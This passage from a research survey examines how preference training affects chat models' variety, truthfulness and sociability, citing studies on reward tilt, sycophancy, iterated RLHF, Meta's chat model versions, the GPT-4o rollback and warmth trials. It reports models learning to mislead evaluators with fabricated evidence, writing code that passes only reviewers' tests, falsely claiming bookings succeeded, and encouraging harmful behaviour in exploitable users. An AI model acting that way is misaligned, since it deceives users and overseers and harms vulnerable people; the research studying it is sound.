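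These findings are consistent with the results of the poetry contests. A reader who wants one good poem is usually better off with a tuned model, and tuning can produce more acceptable answers while making them more alike. The first café owner benefits, and so may someone who asks for five ideas and keeps two. People who read many answers lose out, as do readers who would have chosen the adenosine answer.

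### Training for variety on purpose

If preference training narrows a model's output because it always favors the answers raters like most, a developer can change which answers it favors. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary DPO loss, with β at 0.1, and changes only how preference pairs are selected.

Suppose the model writes six stories about a doctor:

| Story | Reward |
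|---|---|
| Dr. Amelia nurses her father | 9 |
| Dr. Amelia nurses her mother | 8.5 |
| Dr. Amelia nurses her brother | 8 |
| A surgeon discovers a forged diploma | 7 |
| Dr. Amelia nurses her father, badly told | 3 |
| Fragments of computer code | 2 |

A common way to build a training pair is to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Here, that teaches the model to write about Dr. Amelia instead of printing code. Lanchantin and colleagues instead divide the answers by a reward threshold, then prefer the most unusual answer above it to the least unusual one below it. With a threshold of 6, they prefer the answer about the forged diploma to the badly told Amelia story. This teaches the model to move away from its usual answers, but only towards ones that meet the threshold.

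This approach uses a threshold to keep bad answers from being favored, so it is more selective than Soft Preference Learning, which preserves some bad answers along with the good ones.

The method also has drawbacks. Above the threshold, a story's score no longer matters, so a 7 can beat a 9 by being more unusual, and a developer who sets the threshold too low will get odd but mediocre stories. In the example, the fragments of code are never the rejected answer because they are the most unusual of the bad ones, so this pair doesn't directly train the model to avoid them. The scores also still come from a reward model, so an unconventional story that scores 5 will never be the preferred answer, even if some readers would have loved it.

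"Unusual" here means different from the same model's other answers, so this measures variety rather than originality. Ten different clichés would score well, and the forged diploma could count as unusual even if the reader has seen it before.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes a newer method that gives the base model more pretraining on creative writing, selected for its range of styles and narratives, before applying reinforcement learning. The rationale is that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. That fits the inheritance view. If a model often produces Dr. Amelia because it has learned few other doctor characters, changing the rewards will add only limited variety.

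## Whether truthfulness suffers

A user writes, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. What else can you see from there?" One answer accepts this and lists the pyramids and the lights of big cities. Another explains that nobody can see the wall from the Moon. If a rater prefers the first answer, the preference data will record it as the better one. A rater may also approve of a wrong answer because its argument is convincing, even if it doesn't agree with the user. Whether a model becomes less truthful depends on how often raters make these mistakes and how training handles them.

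### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues start from the optimal solution to the training objective, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Take a request that contains a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that agree before preference training and $q$ the share afterwards. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. Then

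$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. (In their paper, β is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a large β means strong optimization.) They call a reward model's leaning towards agreement "reward tilt".

Suppose the SFT model agrees with the false claim about the wall 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher than every correction. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap means raters prefer agreement 52.5% of the time, a very slight bias. Training raises agreement from 20% to 40% at β = 0.1, and to 65% at β = 0.05.

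A low initial rate of agreement protects a model only while optimization is mild. If the model initially agrees 1% of the time, the same gap raises this to 2.7% at β = 0.1, but to 99.6% at β = 0.01.

Average scores can hide the problem. Suppose there are ten equally likely ways of agreeing. Raters prefer each of nine to the correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so clumsy that they prefer the correction 95% of the time. The agreeing answers average about 0.11 points lower than the correction, so the reward model seems to favor the truth. But training can avoid the clumsy answer, so at β = 0.1 agreement still rises from 20% to 63%.

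### How often rewards favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common reward tilt is by adding a wrong belief to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The challenge produced slightly more tilt than the stated belief.

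This figure applies only to prompts with a planted mistake, and on most of them the rewards favored correction. Because it is based on averages, strong optimization could increase agreement on more prompts than it suggests. That may help explain why a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than its SFT version did across the whole set of prompts. Larger reward gaps on the prompts where agreement scored higher could also explain it.

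In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and also if it was truthful. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. However, at β = 0.1, a 56/44 preference multiplies the odds of an answer by about 11, and this applies to a preference for truth as well as to a preference for agreement.

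Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Anthropic's chat model Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts by a model told to be sycophantic, so raters would probably do better with ordinary mistakes.

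### Reward models that reduce sycophancy

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt users' suggestions or repeat their mistakes about who had written a poem. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes, and its feedback on users' texts depended more on whether the users said they liked them. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT must have contributed. Reinforcement learning didn't remove it, which suggests that the reward model didn't strongly discourage it.

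Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a clearer counterexample. They asked OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. They then used the reward model from Starling, another open project, to select the highest-scoring of several comments. The more comments there were to choose from, the less the selected comment depended on the user's opinion. With a different reward model, UltraRM, the selected comments became more sycophantic.

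A reward model doesn't have to favor flattery. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling's may have avoided it because it learned only from AI preferences, although the AI that supplied them was somewhat sycophantic. The reward model may also have been too small to learn the pattern. After reinforcement learning against this reward model, however, Starling's chat model was more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model it started from. The difference was small and the test used only 100 poems, so it could be noise.

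In both studies, using a reward model to pick the best answer reduced a kind of sycophancy that reinforcement learning did not reduce. One possible reason is that picking an answer affects only the current request, while a model trained with reinforcement learning carries over habits it learned on many other requests. If so, testing a reward model by picking answers may not predict the effects of training on it.

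### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the first example about the wall, the penalty is 0.1 points, which exactly cancels the gap. In the example with ten ways of agreeing, it is 0.19, even though no penalty seemed necessary based on the average scores. They prove that this correction keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence.

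The guarantee covers only what preference training adds, so a model that agreed with the misconception 20% of the time after SFT would still do so. The developer also has to know which requests contain a false belief and which answers endorse it. This is hard when an answer takes the user's premise for granted without explicitly agreeing with it, and a model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to endorse false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

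Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but Papadatos and Freedman had tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a reward model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic answers, and subtracted its score from the reward. Selecting comments by UltraRM's original reward had made them more sycophantic, but selecting by the corrected reward made them less so. With Starling's reward model, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, and the corrected reward reduced it further. They left measuring any loss in general quality to later work.

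### When wrong answers become more convincing

Well-argued mistakes are harder to recognize than agreement, which is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces more of these mistakes. They compared an SFT model with the same model after reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of the later step. The models either answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People with relevant experience then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

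| | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading questions, reward model from judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the second reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers to reading questions after training, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. That reward model was trained on ratings from evaluators who had no time limit, so hurried ratings can't fully explain the result.

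When they argued for a wrong answer, the trained models made up more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, so the reviewers relied more on running a few tests of their own. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

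The programming result does not strictly come from preference training, because Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, a reward they chose because it resembled how people check code. This is a poor verifiable reward, and the result shows that an automatic check can cause the same problem as preference training if it is as easy to satisfy as a hurried reader.

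As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the original training. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On reading questions, the models learned to choose the right answer without learning to explain it, so people often remained unsure. A company that compared the two kinds of training by approval alone would have chosen the original, which misled people.

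### Telling customers what they want to hear

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined models from their earlier work on hindsight ratings, in which AI stand-ins played the customers of a shopping assistant. The RLHF version had learned from immediate satisfaction. (A later section covers the versions trained on hindsight ratings.)

The customer wants a product with a certain feature. In the assistant's information, the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or is listed without any mention of it. The table shows how often the assistant based on Llama-3-8b claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

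| What the assistant's information says | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An assistant that says yes to everything would also score well in the first row, so the improvement there is not evidence of greater accuracy.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether RLHF had made the model's beliefs about the products less accurate or had made its claims diverge from those beliefs. They asked it multiple-choice questions about the features and treated the probabilities it assigned to the options as its beliefs. These probabilities changed less than its claims did. After RLHF, the model often claimed that a product had a feature while assigning that a low probability. Better product information would therefore not solve the problem.

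After RLHF, the assistant also made more statements that were true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These statements were associated with nearly twice as large a drop in the value of customers' purchases as before RLHF. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the assistant's responses earned a perfect satisfaction rating.

The shop is close to a worst case because customers can't check a claim before rating it and a yes always pleases them. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, four kinds of empty or misleading language increased by about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. The figures for false claims about products are more reliable than these, because an AI judge labeled the four kinds of language and human raters agreed with each other very little about them.

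### Learning whom to mislead

A model usually has little information about paid annotators, but a user who gives a thumbs-up has just revealed something about themselves in the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how a model can use that information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users over several rounds.

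In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use or violent impulses, and some gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

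This would barely show in an average over all users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were exploitable. Some remedies also backfired. When another AI filtered the harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and instead began to talk users out of the trip. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

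These results show what training can do when users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how often real users do so. Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' instructions and chose settings where they expected problems. They argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly be exploitable, so the 2% result matters more than the results where every user is. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users (see the next section).

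### Whether the loss begins with imitation

Truthfulness, like variety, may fall mostly before a model is trained on comparisons. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters before fine-tuning, after SFT, and after either DPO or PPO-based RLHF. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%, mostly during SFT.

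This result weakens the argument that learning from comparisons makes models less truthful, but the preference data could still be responsible. The SFT examples were the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, so the models were already learning to imitate what raters liked. This suggests that developers can't avoid the problem by training only on the preferred answers. The result provides little evidence about SFT on answers that experts have checked for accuracy.

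Part of the loss may come from a greater tendency to agree with users. Li and colleagues also asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups, and the share of yes answers rose from less than 40% to more than 80%, again mostly during SFT. The researchers suspect the helpfulness data caused this tendency. But the TruthfulQA questions contained no stated opinion to agree with, and such small models may have known few of the answers to begin with. The 25% drop is presumably relative, since guessing among four or five options gets 20% to 25% right.

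### Whether the older findings describe current models

Most of the models in these experiments came out in 2023 or 2024, and many were small. Sharma and colleagues reported that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged it, and that a user's wrong suggestion lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. Both models have since been replaced several times, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for assistants in 2026.

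Shapira and colleagues write that sycophancy can persist even in frontier models, but they cite a 2025 study for this and give no rates. Although their own figure of 30–40% is more recent than the others, it describes how reward models score prepared answers, not how often current assistants mislead people. It therefore can't show whether assistants have become more or less truthful since 2023.

Greater capability could reduce the harm to truthfulness or increase it. A model that knows more should endorse fewer falsehoods before preference training, so the training has fewer to amplify. GPT-4 was the most resistant to wrong suggestions of the five assistants Sharma and colleagues tested. But Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic. A more capable model may also be better at defending a wrong answer.

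The mechanism doesn't depend on a model's age, so it could still affect current models. To measure this, a developer would need to ask the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief in the prompt, both before and after preference training. Asking the finished model only the version with the mistaken belief wouldn't distinguish sycophancy from ignorance or show which stage of training caused either.

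## Whether effects build up over training rounds and model generations

Developers usually train a chat model on preferences more than once. A slight bias could grow with each round, or new data could correct the previous round's mistakes. Which happens depends on what the new data contains and which model each round starts from.

### How a slight preference compounds

Suppose again that an SFT model writes two stories equally often and that 60% of raters prefer story A. One round at β = 1 raises A's share to 60%. If the developer trains on the same preferences again and still measures the KL penalty from the original model, A's optimal share stays at 60%. If the penalty is instead measured from the previous round's model, each round multiplies the odds of A by 1.5. Its share reaches 69% after two rounds, 84% after four and 98% after ten. In general, $t$ rounds of this kind give the same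 result as one round with β divided by $t$.

The same compounding can happen without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study a loop in which people pick their favorites among a model's outputs and the next model is trained to imitate those picks. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers users four images and enlarges the one they choose, and a public dataset collects the enlarged images. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if people choose among very many candidates, $t$ rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/$t$. With only two candidates per choice, the effect builds more slowly, but story A would still reach 89% after ten rounds.

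Data from outside the loop limits the drift. If half of each round's training data has the original even mix of stories, A's share levels off at 59%, even with very many candidates. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a bounded distance of the original as long as every round includes some real data. But *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) reports experiments in which the variety of wording fell by about 36% when fresh data made up 1% of the new training data or less. More fresh data slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

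The reason raters disagree also matters. Suppose 60% of people always want a story like A and 40% always want one like B. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each choice is made by one group or the other, in proportion to their size, the model can settle near a 60/40 mix instead of collapsing. There must be many candidates for each choice, so that both groups can find what they want. With four candidates, A's share would settle at about 68%. With two, it would climb towards 100%, because A wins 60% of the time whenever a pair contains both stories. Most preference data consists of choices between two answers, so the result offers less protection against collapse than it seems to.

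The proofs assume that a model learns its training data perfectly, and Ferbach and colleagues tested theirs on simple synthetic data and small images. These results show that slight preferences can compound, but not how fast this happens in a chat model.

### Fresh comparisons and fresh starts

A reward model is another source of error, because its scores are less reliable for the new kinds of answers that training produces. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, called overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often falls. Collecting new comparisons on the model's latest answers should correct the scores where they have become misleading.

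Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether effects build up over four rounds of training. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters, and its scores were treated as the true quality of the answers. Much smaller reward models were trained on its choices, and a chat model with 410 million parameters was trained to score well on them. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 requests. The KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.0001), so the chat model could move far from its starting point.

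In the first round, the true score turned negative once the KL divergence from the SFT model passed about 200. When each round restarted training from the SFT model, the true score in the fourth round stayed positive even beyond that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Reward models did best when trained on comparisons from all rounds. Some of that advantage came from having more data, but reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 requests also did much better than in the first round, so new comparisons helped even without a larger dataset.

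The starting point of each round also mattered, and restarting from the SFT model gave the best results. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model instead, it overoptimized in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model had new data. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning the model had concentrated on too few answers. If they are right, losing variety in one round can prevent a later round from improving quality. Starting partway between the old and new models worked better than continuing from the previous round's model, but the worst runs still did not recover.

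In this experiment, the simulated rater's preferences are correct by definition. New comparisons corrected the reward models' errors in predicting those preferences, but they can't correct a bias in the raters themselves. Repeated rounds can therefore reduce reward model errors while compounding rater bias.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chat model

Nie and colleagues at Meta built 15 versions of a social chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before its public launch and eight after.

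In each cycle, the team sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare pairs of replies, and trained reward models on their choices. Candidate models then wrote several replies to users' messages, and the team kept the highest-scoring ones as SFT examples. A small amount of DPO fixed urgent safety and style problems before reinforcement learning against the reward model. SFT started from Llama 3.1, similar to the fresh starts that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. But much of the data came from conversations with earlier versions, so habits could still pass from one version to the next.

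After launch, the team tested each new version on randomly chosen users for seven days. It measured engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters during the week) and engagement depth (how much they used them if they used them at all). Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Version 12 was the exception, leaving breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowering depth by 2.9%. A reward model based on user conversations had scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. A second reward model, based on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors, had scored them higher 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had overfitted to the first reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat anything above 65% as unsafe, and check for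 large differences between the two reward models' results. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

The reward models also needed regular retraining. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch of fixed conversations, but only 57.2% on October's. For conversations that annotators held themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than guessing. Adding October's data raised accuracy on the October batches to 72.1% for fixed conversations and 64.4% for annotators' own. These results support collecting fresh data and suggest that a developer who kept optimizing against an old reward model would soon be relying on inaccurate predictions of annotators' preferences.

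Users produce fresh data for free, but the team found their reactions unsafe to optimize directly, for four reasons:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up favored long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the signal rewarded flattery.
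- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, had very different ratios of positive to negative reactions. A reward model could therefore score well by recognizing the activity without judging the reply.
- Reward models paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

The team therefore left predictions of two signals out of reinforcement learning and used them only as extra scores for choosing SFT examples. The signals were whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

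Models can pick up stylistic habits from the old conversations they are trained on. In one test, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. An earlier version of the model may have written those turns, so a habit could persist even if the reward model no longer favors it. The team began removing stock phrases and inconsistent formatting from its training conversations, and reports that this reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live use.

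Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting. Wrongful refusals, for example, rose in some middle versions but fell from over 20% to under 5% overall. Preachy replies also became less common. Emoji use is a weaker example because, although it fell after spiking around versions 11 and 12, the team's figures show that version 15 still used emojis in more than three times as many replies as version 1.

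General ability suffered, but the loss showed little sign of building up over training rounds. Version 7 solved 50.5% of a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for Meta's chat version of the same Llama model. However, most such scores stayed stable or improved between versions 2 and 7, so repeated rounds don't seem to have caused most of the gap. The team did not report comparable measures of sycophancy or of how much replies differed between users.

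### What a seven-day test cannot show

A one-week test can show whether people use a new version more than the old one, but not whether they will still do so in the second month. Suppose every new version raises engagement by 5% in its first week because it feels new, and the effect then disappears. Eight consecutive tests would each show a 5% gain, which would compound to 48%, but engagement over the year would stay flat.

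Meta's total engagement grew over the nine months after launch, which counts against the extreme version of that story. But Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't explain all the growth. Some of the gains also came from a new feature rather than better replies. Letting the characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in its own test. To measure the lasting effect of the updates, the team would have needed to keep some users on an old version for months.

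Another problem with engagement depth is that it averages only over people who used the characters, and a new version can change who those people are. If the new version draws in many casual users, depth could fall even though nobody uses the characters less than before.

The test also misses harm that doesn't reduce use. And because it compares each version with the one before, it could miss a slow decline. If each version agreed with users' mistakes 1% more often than its predecessor, no single comparison would look alarming.

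### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An engagement test could detect version 12's failure. By contrast, users liked OpenAI's GPT-4o update in testing.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

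OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the favorable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

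The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

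This OpenAI update is the clearest public case of a company giving more weight to immediate approval and getting a more sycophantic model. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. OpenAI also describes a sudden change from a new mix of rewards, and doesn't indicate that sycophancy had been growing through earlier updates.

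The fast reversal supports the view that developers can correct side effects, at least when the change is obvious within two days.

### Whether newer models are more alike

Comparisons of models released over several years could reveal slower changes. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, a Duke University study, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) examined 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model responded once to each of the 100 real requests that Jiang and colleagues had used. It also completed the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects. This creativity test asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a shoe or a hammer.

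The researchers sorted the models into nine periods by release date. Within each period, they measured the embedding distance between answers to the same prompt from different providers' models.

| | Average distance, earliest period | Average distance, latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | about 0.50 | below 0.40 |
| Real requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 |

Distance fell by more than a fifth on the creativity test but only by about 5% on real requests, where most of the decline came from 2025 onwards. To check that no single model drove the result, Patel and colleagues recalculated both trends 1,000 times, each time picking one model at random per provider and period. Both trends pointed downwards every time, but this is weaker support than 1,000 repetitions suggest, because many providers can have had only one model, or none, in a given period, so there was often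 little to choose from.

The early periods also contain few models, so each one has a large effect on the results. Some of the change could come from differences in which companies released models in each period. In the creativity test, the researchers turned each model's whole list of uses for an object into a single embedding, so lists that had become more similar in length or layout could look more similar in content too. The researchers list response length as one of the things future work should check.

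Even if providers' models did become more alike, each model could still have become more varied. Suppose one company's model always compares time to a river and another's always compares it to a thief. Later, both models use each image half the time. The two companies' answers never matched before and now match half the time, so the distance between providers has fallen, even though each model has become more varied. With only one answer per prompt, the study's data can't show whether this happened or each model lost variety. Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but they measured only similarity, not whether the ideas were original or any good.

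### Whether newer models are more eager to befriend users

Kirk and colleagues found a steeper trend in relationship-seeking behavior, which includes showing emotion, joking, claiming to have had life experiences and taking a personal interest in the user. They tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. Each model answered 100 prompts once, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

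This is a large change in a short time. However, the prompts were designed to bring out the trait, so the increase in everyday conversations could be smaller. The result also depends on a single AI judge.

The trend toward friendlier models may affect truthfulness. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted Llama 3.1 from strongly avoiding relationships to strongly seeking them, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. The two traits can therefore change together within one model. Newer models did not necessarily become more sycophantic as they became friendlier, though, because their developers may have trained against sycophancy at the same time.

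### Why the trends don't identify a cause

Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain why current models are so sociable. This is plausible, since people in their month-long trial found the friendlier versions more engaging at first. But a company can also decide that its assistant should be warm and write that into its SFT examples or its instructions to annotators. Preference training would then be one way to carry out that decision, and other methods might have produced the same personality.

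Growing similarity has even more possible causes. Patel and colleagues say they can't account for shared data, common training techniques or distillation, in which a developer trains a model directly on another model's answers.

Preference training was already standard for chat models in 2023, so its presence alone can't explain a change since then. For it to be the cause, companies would have to be doing more of it now or doing it differently, and they seldom publish enough for others to check.

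Researchers could test this with open models by repeating the stage-by-stage comparison, with the same prompts, on several generations of one family, such as Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. If the loss of diversity at the preference step grew from one generation to the next, that would suggest preference training has a growing effect. If the newer base or SFT models were already more uniform and the preference step removed no more diversity than before, the cause would be earlier in training, possibly in SFT examples written by preference-tuned models.

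## How users' judgements change over weeks of use

Someone who enjoys a chatbot's jokes at first may be tired of them three weeks later. The timing view is correct only if such changes are common and run in a consistent direction. Several research teams have followed people for weeks to see whether they do.

None of these teams gave people versions of a model from before and after preference training. Two varied a trait that such training may favor, warmth in one trial and agreement in the other. The rest varied only whether people used AI or what they talked to it about.

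### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues built their trial around the difference between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. For example, someone can open the same phone app fifty times a day while enjoying it less every month.

This matters for training because companies collect signs of both liking and wanting. A thumbs-up mostly reflects liking, while return visits, which Meta used to judge its social chat model, also reflect wanting. If people came to like a model less but want it more, usage figures could rise and hide the decline in liking.

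Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the model was, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over.

### Five levels of warmth

The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked with a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, chosen at random. The versions ranged from a cold one that was formal and distant to a warm one that made the most effort to befriend the user. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

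The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. Written instructions are simpler, but users can persuade a model to ignore them. In tests at a slightly stronger setting than the trial used, requests to change style barely affected the steered model, while models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale.

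The researchers trained the vector with a variant of DPO on pairs whose "preferred" answer was always the warmer one. No rater had chosen those answers, so the trial shows how people respond to warmth, not how training on their choices would have changed the model.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, averaged over the month.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Lead of the warm versions, in points |
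|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 |
| Likeable | 5.4 |
| Helpful | 0.2 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | 6.0 |
| More like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

The lead in engagingness was 11 points in the first conversation and 4 points in the twentieth. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per conversation and the cold ones gained 0.19. So habituation to warmth explains only about half of the change, and the rest came from people growing fonder of the cold versions. People also preferred moderate warmth to the strongest setting. (The typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from the unsteered Llama to that favorite level.)

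These figures support Kirk and colleagues' claim that first impressions overestimate later approval of warmth. The lead of warm versions over cold ones shrank, but on average people would still have rated a warm version higher on the last day. Ratings from week four would therefore still reward warmth, though less, and training with a small β can turn even a small advantage into a large one. At the rate observed, the lead would have vanished after a little over two more weeks, but it could equally have leveled off, and the trial ended too soon to tell.

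Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were about the same for the warm and cold versions, and the difference between them did not change clearly over the month. People gave these ratings right after each conversation, before they could know how any advice would turn out, so even the last day's ratings were not made in hindsight.

Like warmth, conversations about personal matters lost their appeal over time. They started out 2.6 points more engaging than conversations about politics, but were hardly more engaging on average over the whole month. People also rated them 4.3 points less helpful. Some habituation may therefore come from the kind of conversation, regardless of the model's manner.

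### Growing attachment without better health

Users' sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew by 1.9 points per week across all versions of the AI, and faster with the warmer ones. Over the same period, users felt less and less understood by the AI, also at a faster rate with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues see this as users wanting the AI more while liking it less.

However, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. The question was about a weekend pause in earlier weeks and about the end of the conversations in the last week, so part of the increase may be an ordinary reaction to an ending.

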